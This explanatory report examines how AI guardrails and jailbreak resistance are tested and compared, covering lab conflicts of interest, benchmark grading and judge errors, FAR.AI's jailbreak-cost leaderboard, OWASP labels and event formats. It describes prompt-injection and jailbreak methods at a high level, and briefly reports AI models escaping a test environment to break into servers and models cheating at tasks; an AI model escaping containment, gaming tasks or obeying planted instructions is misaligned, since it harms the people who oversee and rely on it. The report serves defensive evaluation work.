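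SE Labs' *Public and private testing* describes how the British laboratory tries to limit vendors' influence over its published results. SE Labs doesn't publish comparisons paid for by one of the competitors. Vendors in its group tests must decide whether to publish before the test starts, so they can't back out after a poor result. However, a vendor that pays for a report on a single product can keep it private after seeing the score. SE Labs funds its group tests by selling consultancy to vendors, so it also depends on the industry for money.

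A commitment to publish is probably the most useful of these safeguards, because it works even when the vendor pays. For single-product tests, a public register would serve the same purpose. The laboratory would list each test before it began, so readers could see which tests never produced a report. AMTSO already posts plans for public tests, but version 1.2 of its standard doesn't offer confirmation for private tests. A laboratory that never publishes a test can also have the test's listing removed.

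AMTSO has interests of its own. SecureIQLab's *RSA Conference 2026* notes that the laboratory is a member of AMTSO and won its 2025 Ambassador Award. The standard also commits AMTSO to publicly defending compliant tests against accusations of improper behaviour, so it is not a neutral judge of complaints. Its mixed membership offers some protection, because vendors have a strong incentive to object to a test that favours a competitor.

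### What antivirus testing can teach

AMTSO's rules for vendors address ways that companies could distort a test they know about. One rule concerns "golden samples", which are versions of a product that a vendor builds to do well in a test and never gives to ordinary customers. Another requires participants to disclose any feature that treats files differently because of names or folders that testers are known to use. The standard also forbids vendors from changing a product during a test to affect the result, but allows normal updates.

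Vendors may find these tricks easier with guardrails than with antivirus programs. Many guardrails run on the vendor's own servers, where the vendor could recognise a laboratory's account and apply stricter settings to it. The laboratory would have no installed copy to compare with a customer's. AMTSO relies on statements signed by participants, but many vendors never become participants and so aren't bound by them. As a stronger check, the laboratory could buy a second account under another name, send the same sample of messages to both accounts and compare the verdicts.

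Vendor review can also inflate scores. Suppose a laboratory records 2% of its verdicts wrongly, and a product has really blocked 500 of 1,000 attacks. The laboratory would mark about ten blocked attacks as missed and ten missed attacks as blocked. The vendor has reason to dispute only the first ten, so the score after review would be 51% instead of the correct 50%. This error grows with the laboratory's error rate and is largest for products that miss the most attacks. Laboratories can correct for it by rechecking a random sample of passes as well as the failures that vendors dispute.

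Access to disputes can also be unequal. AMTSO lets a laboratory offer them only to participants, or only to clients who pay for consultancy, if it states this in the test plan. If only some vendors took part, the laboratory must disclose this next to the scores. SecureIQLab's plan is less restrictive because every participating vendor can dispute its results, and any change to the scoring applies to all products.

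Vendors also learn from reviews what to repair. After NSS Labs found ways past firewalls from Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet, both companies quickly released fixes, according to NSS Labs' *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products*. Customers benefit from these fixes, but the published score then describes a version they should no longer be running. A retest with the same attacks would show only whether the vendor had closed those gaps, so the laboratory needs new attacks to find out whether the product has become better at stopping attacks in general.

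## How test results become industry practice

A laboratory's score describes one product on one date. For a finding to change how companies in general protect their AI systems, other testers have to reproduce it, somebody has to turn it into a recommended control, an industry group or regulator has to adopt that control as a shared minimum, and buyers have to require it in their contracts.

Test results partly support restricting what agents can do. System-level defences such as Progent kept adaptive attacks to a low success rate in tests by Ma and colleagues and by Narisetty and colleagues. But when Li and colleagues tried such defences on less predictable tasks, most left agents able to do very little work. Repeated testing therefore narrowed the recommendation to hard limits on the few actions that can do serious harm.

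One such limit would bar an assistant from paying an account whose number came only from outside material, unless the user confirms it. An industry group could make this a minimum requirement for any assistant that moves money. The bank needs a contract term it can check, so it could require that none of 300 injections written by its own staff leads to a payment. That result would put the failure rate for such attacks below about 1%. The bank should also require the assistant to complete a stated share of ordinary payments, since a vendor could otherwise comply by blocking every payment.

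Repeating other people's tests is getting easier. *Jailbreak Foundry*, a system that turns papers about jailbreaks into working software, reproduced 30 published attacks in one shared setup and usually matched the original success rates.

### Good testing and good security

Guidance on testing a system differs from guidance on securing it. Publishing a detector's threshold is good testing practice, but it doesn't protect anyone by itself. Security guidance covers measures such as asking the user to confirm a payment, which is good practice even if nobody has measured its effect. NIST, the US standards institute, covers testing in AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. A company could follow such guidance perfectly and report accurate test results for a product that is still very insecure.

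Conley and Chang suggest that companies publish attack success rates for each family of attack whenever they release a model, and hold back a release that does worse against the most important attack methods. They also suggest a manual review of any model whose results on single prompts and in conversation differ by more than 15 percentage points. By that rule, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Amazon Nova 2 Lite would all need a review, although Nova 2 Lite did better in conversation. The rule helps spot models that need both tests, but it doesn't identify the most dangerous ones, because a model that failed half the time in both tests would not need a review.

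The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses a more demanding method, the safety case. This is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. In the bank's safety case, one step might be that an injection in a payslip can't cause a payment, and the test with 300 injections would support it. Another might be that staff respond to alerts within an hour. No guardrail benchmark measures staff response times, so the bank would have to run a drill.

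### MLCommons' grades before and under attack

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that began as a project to benchmark computing speed, is trying to build a shared test of resistance to jailbreaks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5, which grades AI models but not guardrails sold separately. The test sends a model 1,200 hazardous requests in 12 categories, such as violent crime and privacy, then sends them again disguised with known jailbreak tactics. The same AI judge marks both sets of responses, and the "resilience gap" is the drop in the share of safe responses from the first set to the second.

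The grades depend on how a system compares with a reference system, an open model small enough to run easily. The percentages below are from MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

| Grade | Unsafe responses, compared with the reference system | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No comparison | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to half as many | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times as many | 7.7–23.1% |
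| Fair | One and a half to three times as many | 23.1–46.3% |
| Poor | At least three times as many | 46.3% or more |

A system can therefore give unsafe responses to more than a fifth of requests and still be graded "Good". The grade means that the system is about as safe as the reference model, not that it meets a minimum level of safety.

None of the 39 text systems received a grade above Good under attack. Only four kept their original grade, while 29 fell by one grade and six by two. The average share of safe responses fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. The size of this drop depends on which attack tactics the benchmark includes. Two tactics had a large effect and one had almost none, but the benchmark weights all tactics equally, so adding weak ones would make every system look more secure.

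The judge's mistakes are a bigger problem. On a test set with known answers, which included the jailbreak tactics, it missed 17.1% of unsafe responses and marked 29.7% of safe ones as unsafe. When the systems were under attack, the judge marked 39.9% of their responses as unsafe. The standard correction for such errors gives a true rate of about 19%, slightly less than the 20.1% that the judge marked as unsafe before any attack. Much of the measured fall in safety could therefore come from the judge's errors.

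The correction is rough because the judge's error rate must differ between systems. If the judge wrongly marked 29.7% of every system's safe responses as unsafe, even a perfectly safe system would be graded Fair, yet at least two systems were graded Good under attack. Like many other tests, this one shows that jailbreaks weaken models, but it doesn't reliably show by how much. MLCommons says in its FAQ that the error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

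Buyers can't use the results to choose a model, because MLCommons doesn't name systems while a benchmark is in development. Google, Amazon and NVIDIA employ some of the contributors, so readers can't check whether those companies' models were tested. Version 0.5 of the benchmark covered only open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and the testers skipped any model that failed to run.

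MLCommons planned to publish version 1.0, with named systems and a more accurate judge, in the first quarter of 2026. In February, MLCommons (2026) instead released version 0.7, a classification of attacks that it calls "not a Benchmark release". Its website still lists version 0.5 as a draft, and version 1.0 does not appear to have come out by early December.

The classification addresses a real weakness in how testers choose attacks. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that testers who collect attacks without a scheme include too many famous ones, and that an auditor can't tell why they left others out. In the new scheme, each attack belongs to exactly one category, based on how it manipulates the model, and testers draw attacks from across the categories. The scheme excludes multi-turn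 attacks and injections hidden in documents, so even a finished benchmark of this kind would not cover the bank's main risk.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, names the models it tests and estimates what it costs to jailbreak them. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* measures whether attackers can get help from the models with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester put together.

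An attack first had to work on at least half of eight harmful requests in one of the five domains, and then on at least half of 24 others. Attacks that passed both stages were then tried on all 72 requests in that domain. An attack that got usable help with at least 75% of the 72 counted as a "universal jailbreak".

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
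|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

About 6% of random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks, so someone with the expert's skill would usually find one within one or two tries.

FAR.AI calculated the dollar figures for Grok and Gemini as averages, dividing the cost of the search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A second calculation gives the cost for an attacker who tests candidates one by one and stops at the first reliable jailbreak. That cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain, excluding biology, where no attack qualified. Both calculations are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software. The models rank in the same order in both,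 so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single price.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, exaggerates what a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 achieved. It says the attack worked in every domain tested, but the full report counts a jailbreak if it works in just one domain, and none qualified in biology. A buyer who read only the announcement would be misled about Grok's weaknesses.

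The $14,200 for Claude and GPT is a statistical lower limit, not the amount FAR.AI spent. It is calculated with the same reasoning as the rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials. If these models have a universal jailbreak of the kind tested, FAR.AI is 95% confident that finding it this way would cost at least that much. The limit doesn't apply to adaptive attacks. FAR.AI left them out because of their cost, although it says they can be especially effective against the strongest models.

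When people checked 600 responses, they found that FAR.AI's judge had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 76%, barely enough to qualify, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. In biology, the judge missed a third of successes, which may partly explain why no attack on Grok 4.5 qualified there. It can't be the whole reason, because ten biology attacks qualified against the older Grok 4.3.

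The check leaves more doubt about the zeros because it used older Claude and GPT models. Their 200 responses contained no confirmed jailbreaks, so the check couldn't measure how often the judge would miss one. However, the judge would have had to miss a great many for a weakness like Grok's to go undetected.

The results are also ageing. FAR.AI ran the tests in June and July 2026 and promised updates as new models came out, but does not appear to have published results for the successors to the models it tested. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched a tracker on 1 December that covers newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The tracker's 17 benchmarks include one for indirect prompt injection. The early results in its announcement cover only how often models cheat at their tasks, so they don't show whether FAR.AI's ranking still holds. Gray Swan also tests models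 privately for AI developers. It says it pays for the public tests itself and has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

### A minimum based on defences already in use

FAR.AI used these tests to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet the standard, a model must not reliably give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks in response to the listed jailbreaks or easily found variants. FAR.AI argues that the jailbreaks are mostly public and that two leading developers already block them in products they sell. Other developers could therefore do the same without a scientific breakthrough, and a model that fails the standard is behind the state of the art.

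This is a sensible way to set a minimum, because nobody has to decide how much security is enough. Testers also found no universal jailbreaks in the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one release. What counts as feasible may differ for a small developer, since the strongest safeguards seem to have taken more than a year of work.

The evidence is weaker for the controls that FAR.AI recommends, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that read a model's reasoning or internal activity, and training that gives a developer's instructions priority over a user's. FAR.AI tested each company's complete system, so the results show that some combination of defences works but not which parts matter. Deep and colleagues' test of chatbot secrets addressed that question better by comparing configurations with and without an output filter. To support its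 recommendations in the same way, FAR.AI would need developers to switch off one safeguard at a time and let it repeat the attacks.

The standard also doesn't test whether a model refuses harmless requests. Every request in FAR.AI's test set is harmful, so a model that refused everything would pass. Scale Labs avoids this on its FORTRESS leaderboard by scoring each model separately on producing harmful content and on refusing harmless requests. Any minimum standard that developers must meet should also limit how often a model refuses harmless requests.

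FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. This would mainly protect people other than the buyers. A tax office, for example, has little reason to fear that its own staff will ask for help with explosives, but its business could persuade a developer to improve the model for everyone. The effect would be limited as long as attackers can switch to a model with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI's leaderboard covers only models that developers host themselves, and its researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of the harmful requests.

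For the bank, meeting the standard would count only slightly in a model's favour, because the tests don't use documents or tools. A model that refuses to help with weapons may still follow an instruction written in a payslip.

Biological misuse is one of the AI risks that get the most attention. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research centre GovAI, finds that there is still no accepted way to tell whether safeguards against it work or how they compare between models.

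### Guidance from experts and from incidents

Much security guidance comes from agreement among experts rather than from benchmarks. Examples include the companion guides from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, and OWASP's list of risks. Expert guidance can cover matters that are hard to test, such as who should approve a new tool, and it can appear before anyone has built a benchmark. But it doesn't show how much a control reduces attacks or how many legitimate tasks it stops. If a guide recommends input filtering, the bank still needs tests like Ma and colleagues' to learn how well a filter works.

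The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group with more than 120 members, has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). Organisations would confidentially report security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. The alliance would notify those affected, look for controls that keep failing, and base recommendations on its findings. NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and the proposal went out for comment in August.

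The alliance formed less than a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Incident reports can reveal failures that no tester thought of, but the alliance can't tell from reports alone how often a control fails. If 20 companies report that a guardrail missed an injection, the guardrail may be poor, or it may be the most widely used. The alliance would also need to know how many companies use it and how many attacks it stopped. Confidentiality will probably encourage more reports, but it will make the alliance's advice hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined as of early August, so the exchange could miss incidents that only they know about.

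Incidents and benchmarks are most useful together, because an incident can supply a new test case. Running that test on other products can show whether they have the same weakness, and the test can also show whether a proposed fix works.

Companies also have to decide which weaknesses to repair first. FAR.AI counts every universal jailbreak equally, however much harm it could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a system for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the system gives each jailbreak zero to three points for what an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The draft is open for comment until 21 December, and the forum advises against relying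 on it before then.

The first score, for capability gain, depends on what attackers can already do with other tools, including models with weaker safeguards. This helps a security team set priorities. But if one popular model readily helps with an attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-protected model earns no points, so one developer's poor safeguards could make another developer's weakness look less urgent. A shared minimum such as FAR.AI's would help prevent this by improving the safeguards of the weakest models.

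### Training to the test and stopping at the minimum

When a test becomes a requirement, developers have a reason to train for it. FAR.AI can draw new prompts from more than 100 million combinations and has held some attacks back, so memorising individual prompts is pointless. But the combinations come from only 67 techniques, which a developer could train a filter to recognise. That filter may not recognise new techniques, just as the retrained detector in *PIDS-Bench* learned little beyond the researchers' own style of harmless prompt.

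Some training to the test is useful when the test sets a minimum standard. If every model learned to resist the 67 techniques, attackers would lose their easiest options. Buyers may, however, take a pass as evidence of protection against other attacks. Testers can check whether the protection extends that far by running adaptive attacks and newly invented techniques against models that have passed. A model that resists the listed techniques but fails badly against others has probably learned to resist only those on the list.

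Developers might also stop investing once they reach the minimum. FAR.AI published its standard only in July 2026, so it is too early to know. Anthropic and OpenAI built safeguards that withstood the tests before the standard existed, which suggests that some developers have other reasons to invest.

However, developers seem to concentrate on the areas where they expect the most scrutiny. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Davies reports that every leading model the institute tested could be jailbroken, but that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Similarly, Grok 4.5 closed the gaps in biology that the expert had found in Grok 4.3 but did no better in the other four domains. Putting biological weapons first is reasonable, but a bank that relied on a minimum for weapons and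 hacking would be using tests of the areas developers protect best, while its own risks lie elsewhere.

A requirement can become outdated even if nobody games it. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) includes an index CalypsoAI developed to measure models' resistance to common prompt injections and jailbreaks. In one update, a Qwen3.5 model's score fell from 91 to 73 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 Nano's fell from 91 to 75. The attacks may have become harder, or the models may have changed. A buyer whose contract required a score of 90 would have accepted both models before the update and rejected them after it.

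The bank can allow for this by naming the exact version of the test it will use to accept a product, then requiring the vendor to run each later version within, say, three months of its release. The vendor would report the product's scores on both the original and the later version, and have a fixed time to repair any serious weakness. The score on the original version would show whether the product had got worse, and the score on the later version would show whether it could cope with newer attacks.

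## Shared labels, formats and interfaces

A contract that requires new test scores every few months only works if the bank can read the scores and connect the product to its other systems. Testers need a test harness, software that sends the same inputs to every product and records the responses. Other people need results they can read and combine with their own. In daily use, the guardrail also has to exchange alerts and decisions with the bank's monitoring and identity systems. A product that meets one of these needs may not meet the others. For example, a harness can work with only a yes or no from the product, but the bank's security staff also need to know which customer sent the message.

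### Translating verdicts

Some guardrails sit between an application and its model, while others are services that the application calls, so the harness needs a separate connector for each product. A faulty connector can distort the score, as happened with CaMeL in Wang and colleagues' tests.

The harness also has to translate each product's verdicts into common terms. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a set of rules for controlling agents while they run, has the verdicts allow, warn, deny and escalate, and can also redact part of the text. OWASP's *Supported hooks*, part of its Agent Observability Standard, has allow, deny and modify. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal for monitoring agents' network traffic, records only allow or deny.

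Some of these labels are misleading. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* defines "warn" as permitting an action and flagging it for review, so an attack that gets this label still goes through. "Escalate" means that a person must approve the action, so the result of an automated test depends on the decision the harness is set to assume for that person.

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests to each of two imaginary guardrails. Guardrail X can only allow or block, and it blocks 800 attacks and 20 harmless requests. Guardrail Y blocks 600 attacks, redacts 300, flags 50 without changing them and allows 50. It also blocks 10 harmless requests, redacts 60 and flags 30.

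| Verdicts that count as a detection | X, attacks caught | Y, attacks caught | X, false positives | Y, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80% | 60% | 2% | 1% |
| Block or redact | 80% | 90% | 2% | 7% |
| Block, redact or flag | 80% | 95% | 2% | 10% |

X catches more attacks than Y if only blocks count, but fewer if redactions count too. A careless tester could count redactions of attacks as detections without counting redactions of harmless requests as false positives. Y would then beat X on both measures, with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

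None of these rules measures how many attacks Y actually stopped. To measure that, the harness has to pass the redacted messages to the application and check whether the attacks still work. Suppose 120 of the 300 do, because Y removed a suspicious phrase but left the instruction. If every attack that either tool passes unchanged also succeeds, Y stopped 780 attacks and X stopped 800.

The right translation also depends on the type of attack. If a customer types a payment card number into a chat, removing the number is probably better than blocking the whole message, but removing half of an injection may achieve nothing. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) counts redacting a legitimate request as a false positive. But its scoring table for attacks mentions only blocking and logging, so it is unclear how much credit a product would get for redacting a card number.

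The effect of a verdict can also depend on when it is issued. Under OWASP's standard, denying a tool call stops the tool from running, while denying a tool's result only stops the agent from using that result and doesn't undo what the tool has already done, such as sending a payment.

A harness should therefore store each product's original verdict, the point at which the product acted and the text it let through. Anyone who disagrees with the tester's translation can then recalculate the scores.

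### Four meanings of "LLM03"

Testers also need shared names for what they tested, and many use the numbers in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications. These numbers are ranks, so they change whenever OWASP reorders the list.

The label LLM03 refers to different risks in different editions of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications. In the first draft of 2023, the third risk was inadequate sandboxing, or failing to isolate the model from other systems, according to ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk*. By July, OWASP (2023) had put training data poisoning third, and it was still there in version 1.1 that October. LLM03 was supply chain risks in the next edition (OWASP, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*) and is excessive agency in the 2026 edition. Meiri uses the 2026 label, and OWASP's announcement quotes a supporter who calls excessive agency "now number three".

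| Edition | LLM03 | Number for supply chain | Number for excessive agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, version 0.5 | Training data poisoning | LLM05 | LLM08 |
| October 2023, version 1.1 | Training data poisoning | LLM05 | LLM08 |
| 2025 | Supply chain | LLM03 | LLM06 |
| 2026 | Excessive agency | LLM04 | LLM03 |

Two vendors can use different numbers for the same risk because OWASP's numbering changes between editions. Lakera's *Framework mapping* lists excessive agency as LLM06, while Meiri, who works for Akamai, calls it LLM03, and each number is correct for one edition. Old pages add to the confusion. For example, OWASP's *LLM05* describes supply chain risks under their 2023 number, with no year in its title.

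Adding the year to a label may not be enough to identify the risk. The July 2023 entry for LLM03, on training data poisoning, refers readers to "LLM03:2023 - Inadequate Sandboxing", a label left over from the earlier draft. A safe label therefore needs the number, the exact edition and the name of the risk, as in "LLM03:2025 Supply Chain". Including the name lets readers notice when the number is wrong.

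A category's number can also stay the same while its definition changes. Prompt injection is first in both the 2025 and 2026 editions, but Meiri notes that the 2026 definition covers more ways to attack. The 2025 category for leaks of an application's hidden instructions has also grown to include descriptions of the application's tools, permissions and workflows. A product that scored 95% on the narrower category may do much worse on the broader one.

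Permanent identifiers would prevent some of this confusion. CVE-2025-32711 will always refer to EchoLeak, even if people later reassess its severity. OWASP could give each risk a permanent code and publish the ranking separately, though a risk would still need a new code or version whenever its definition changed.

### SecureIQLab's category table

A crosswalk maps the categories of one framework to those of another. SecureIQLab's plan includes one that maps its test cases to OWASP's list and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques. SecureIQLab says the plan follows OWASP's 2025 edition, but the crosswalk's section on input security mixes editions.

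| Test case | OWASP label in the plan | Edition that matches |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, indirect and disguised injection (three cases) | LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection | 2025 |
| Toxic content in a vector database | LLM03: Training Data Poisoning | 2023 |
| Personal data and payment card numbers (two cases) | LLM02: Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2025 |
| Oversized prompts | LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption | 2025 |
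| Floods of requests | LLM04: Model Denial of Service | 2023 |

A person can easily correct the mistakes by reading the names, but a program that reads only the numbers will misfile results. Using the 2025 list, it would file the vector database test under supply chain risks and the flood test under data poisoning. Using the 2026 list, it would treat the vector database test as evidence about excessive agency. The bank might then believe that a product limits what an agent can do, when SecureIQLab had tested only whether the product keeps harmful text out of answers.

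The mixture also exaggerates coverage. The eight test cases carry five different numbers but cover only four of the 2025 risks, because oversized prompts and floods of requests both belong under unbounded consumption. These labelling errors matter when somebody adds up scores by category or compares them with another laboratory's, but they don't affect the attacks or the score for each test case.

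OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO. A copy of its code, *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, describes three lists and 20 frameworks, so a crosswalk needs a version number.

A link in a crosswalk means that two categories overlap, not that a test of one also tests the other. The mismatch between categories can grow when someone follows several links in a row. For example, SecureIQLab's plan maps its vector database test to an ATLAS technique called "Poison Training Data", which another crosswalk might link to controls on how a company collects its training data. But the test concerns documents that a model looks up after it has been trained, so a guardrail could pass it without protecting any training data.

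### Formats for results and events

Suppose the bank tests its guardrail by planting an injection in a payslip, and the guardrail blocks it. Four kinds of file could record something about this test or a similar attack in daily use.

| Format | What it carries | What is missing for AI security |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation log | Each test input, response and score, with the settings | A layout that all testers share |
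| SARIF | A scanner's findings, usually with the file and line | Standard fields for an attack success rate or number of attempts |
| OCSF | Security events from systems in use | AI fields in older versions |
| OSCAL | Security controls and the results of assessing them | The details of each attack, unless it links to a log |

An evaluation log is the most useful for comparing products because readers can recalculate the scores from it. The AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, writes a log for each run, but other testing tools use their own layouts. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, proposes a common, signed record of an agent's messages, tool use and reasoning, into which developers could translate existing logs. Such drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. The format was designed to record conversations, so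 testers would have to add the labels and scores.

SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format, was designed for tools that search code for mistakes. It suits scanners that examine agent skills or model files, because they can point to a suspicious line or command. It is a poorer fit for garak or PyRIT, whose findings are conversations in which an attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. These tools could add their own fields for success rates, but other programs might ignore those fields.

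The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives security products common names for the details of an event, such as who acted and when. VentureBeat's *OCSF explained* describes it as a way to spend less time rewriting field names and more time connecting alerts from different products. AI security tools can also use it. AWS describes how the company eightcap feeds OCSF events to AI agents that investigate alerts.

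Version 1.8.0 of OCSF, released on 16 March 2026, added fields for AI models and their messages, according to *Future Proofing the Foundation for AI Ready Security Operations*. According to lmodel, a site that documents the format, the fields can record the prompt and the number of tokens in the response. They describe a model's activity better than a guardrail's. The roles lmodel lists include user, assistant, tool and agent, but a guardrail would have to be "other". Lmodel also lists only three types of event that the AI fields apply to (program requests, database activity and running processes), and these don't include security findings, the more natural type for a guardrail's alert.

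Developers can put details that have no standard field in one called "unmapped". OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* puts an agent's reasoning, model and tool call details there. A monitoring system can accept such an event without interpreting those details, so staff would have to write their own rules to search them.

A product can also support OCSF without supporting the AI fields. Elastic's *Amazon Security Lake* describes a connector for importing security logs that follows OCSF version 1.1.0. If the bank's guardrail sent events in version 1.8.0 through a connector like this, the AI fields might not arrive in a usable form, so the bank should ask both vendors which version they support.

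OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is NIST's format for compliance documents. The software in *GenAI Security Crosswalk* can export a report in OSCAL for ServiceNow and Archer, two systems that companies use to manage compliance. For the payslip test, the report might list a control against prompt injection and the result of assessing it. Readers would still need the evaluation log for the number of attacks and the guardrail's settings.

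### SecureIQLab's four levels of integration

SecureIQLab's plan scores each product on how well it connects to a company's other systems. These include monitoring systems that collect alerts, identity systems that control who can log in, and data-protection systems that look for confidential information.

| Level | Description | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deeply integrated | Built-in connections to all three kinds of system, rules that depend on who the user is, and live export of data | 100% |
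| Partially integrated | Works with common tools, but needs custom connectors or exports data late or incompletely | 75% |
| Minimal integration | Basic logs or interfaces, but no live connection or no information about identity | 25% |
| Isolated | No meaningful connection to other systems | 0% |

The levels are a reasonable first filter. The bank could reject an isolated product without further testing, because nobody would see its alerts unless they logged in to the product.

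The middle levels overlap, however. Suppose a guardrail sends live alerts to common monitoring systems through a custom connector but doesn't identify the user. One assessor could rate it partially integrated (75%) because of the connector, while another could rate it minimal (25%) because it lacks identity information. SecureIQLab could reduce such disagreements by scoring the three connections separately, which would also help buyers who need only one of them.

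A list of features also can't show whether the connections work in practice. SecureIQLab checks each product's logging, alerts and data export before the attacks begin, and examines the quality of alerts during the test. But an alert that the guardrail sends correctly can still be useless if the monitoring system records the time in the wrong time zone, discards the customer's identity or treats a redaction as an ordinary message.

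### Sending a real event between products

A better test makes two products exchange a real event and checks what the receiving one does with it. The bank might decide that five blocked attacks from one customer should suspend that customer's account. It could test the rule with a dummy account:

1. Upload five payslips with planted injections and confirm that the guardrail blocks them.
2. Check that five alerts reach the monitoring system within a minute, with the correct customer, document, time and verdict.
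3. Check that the monitoring system connects the five alerts and asks the identity system to suspend the account.
4. Try to log in to the account and confirm that it fails.

The chain works only if all four steps work. If each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the chain works about 81% of the time. A product could have every connection that SecureIQLab's top level requires and still fail this test.

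Errors are especially likely in identifying the customer. In OWASP's example of an OCSF event, the "user" performing the action is the AI agent, because the agent called the tool. If the bank's events followed that example, a rule that counted blocked attacks by user would attribute every customer's attacks to the assistant. Five attacks from five customers could then cause the assistant to be suspended for everyone. The example also includes a session number, which the bank could use to trace each event to a customer, but only if its monitoring system reads that field.

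The bank should also test verdicts that only one of the products recognises. For example, the guardrail might return "modify" with a cleaned version of a message, when the application handles only "allow" and "deny". If the application treats any unfamiliar verdict as "allow", it will send the original message, including whatever the guardrail removed. Treating unfamiliar verdicts as "deny" is safer, though it will block some customers unnecessarily.

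The bank will learn more from sending one event of each kind (a block, a redaction, an escalation, a very long document and a customer name in another alphabet) than from repeating one event hundreds of times. Repetition adds little here because a connector that loses a field will usually lose it every time. The bank should also disconnect the monitoring system for a few minutes and check whether the missing alerts arrive afterwards. It should rerun these tests after every update to either product, because an update can break the connection.

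Microsoft has automated part of this work for its specification. In one example, a rule forbids an email agent from writing to anyone outside the company, and programs in two languages both return "deny" for the same forbidden message. Other tests check that versions for two more languages return identical verdicts. These tests help companies that use several programming languages. However, the two programs in the email example share core code, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between products written by separate companies.

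### The risks of standardising early

Without common formats, every pair of products needs its own connector. Six guardrails and five monitoring systems would need 30 connectors, but with a shared format they would need only 11, one for each product. Microsoft also points out that companies now have to rewrite the same security rule for every agent framework they use. A bank that wants to replace its guardrail has good reason to avoid that work.

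Several groups are writing standards at once. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification and the Agent Control Standard that OWASP has adopted are different documents with the same abbreviation, ACS. If the bank's contract required "ACS support", a vendor could satisfy it by supporting the wrong one. Resilient Cyber's *AARM and the Case for Standardizing* discusses another proposal for checking agents' actions before they take effect. IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence*, a September 2026 draft, covers the control instructions that agent systems carry.

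The standards are also unfinished. 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* lists three verdicts for OWASP's ACS: allow, deny and modify. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) lists five: permit, deny, modify, ask and defer. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, helped found the standard and sells security products for agents.

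Version 0.1.0 of the standard requires products to support "defer" but doesn't settle what an agent should do when it receives that verdict. One product might wait for a set time and then apply a default decision, while another might send more information and ask again. Both could follow the standard and still fail to work together. The roadmap in *Agent Control Standard*, a copy of the project's code, also doesn't schedule support for "deny" and "modify" in MCP and A2A, two common protocols for connecting agents, until the third full version.

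Standardizing too early can also erase useful distinctions. If everyone adopted a format with only "allow" and "deny", products that redact text would have to report something misleading. A fixed list of risks could become outdated too. If OWASP had kept its 2023 order to avoid confusion, excessive agency would still be ranked eighth, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners think the threat has grown considerably.

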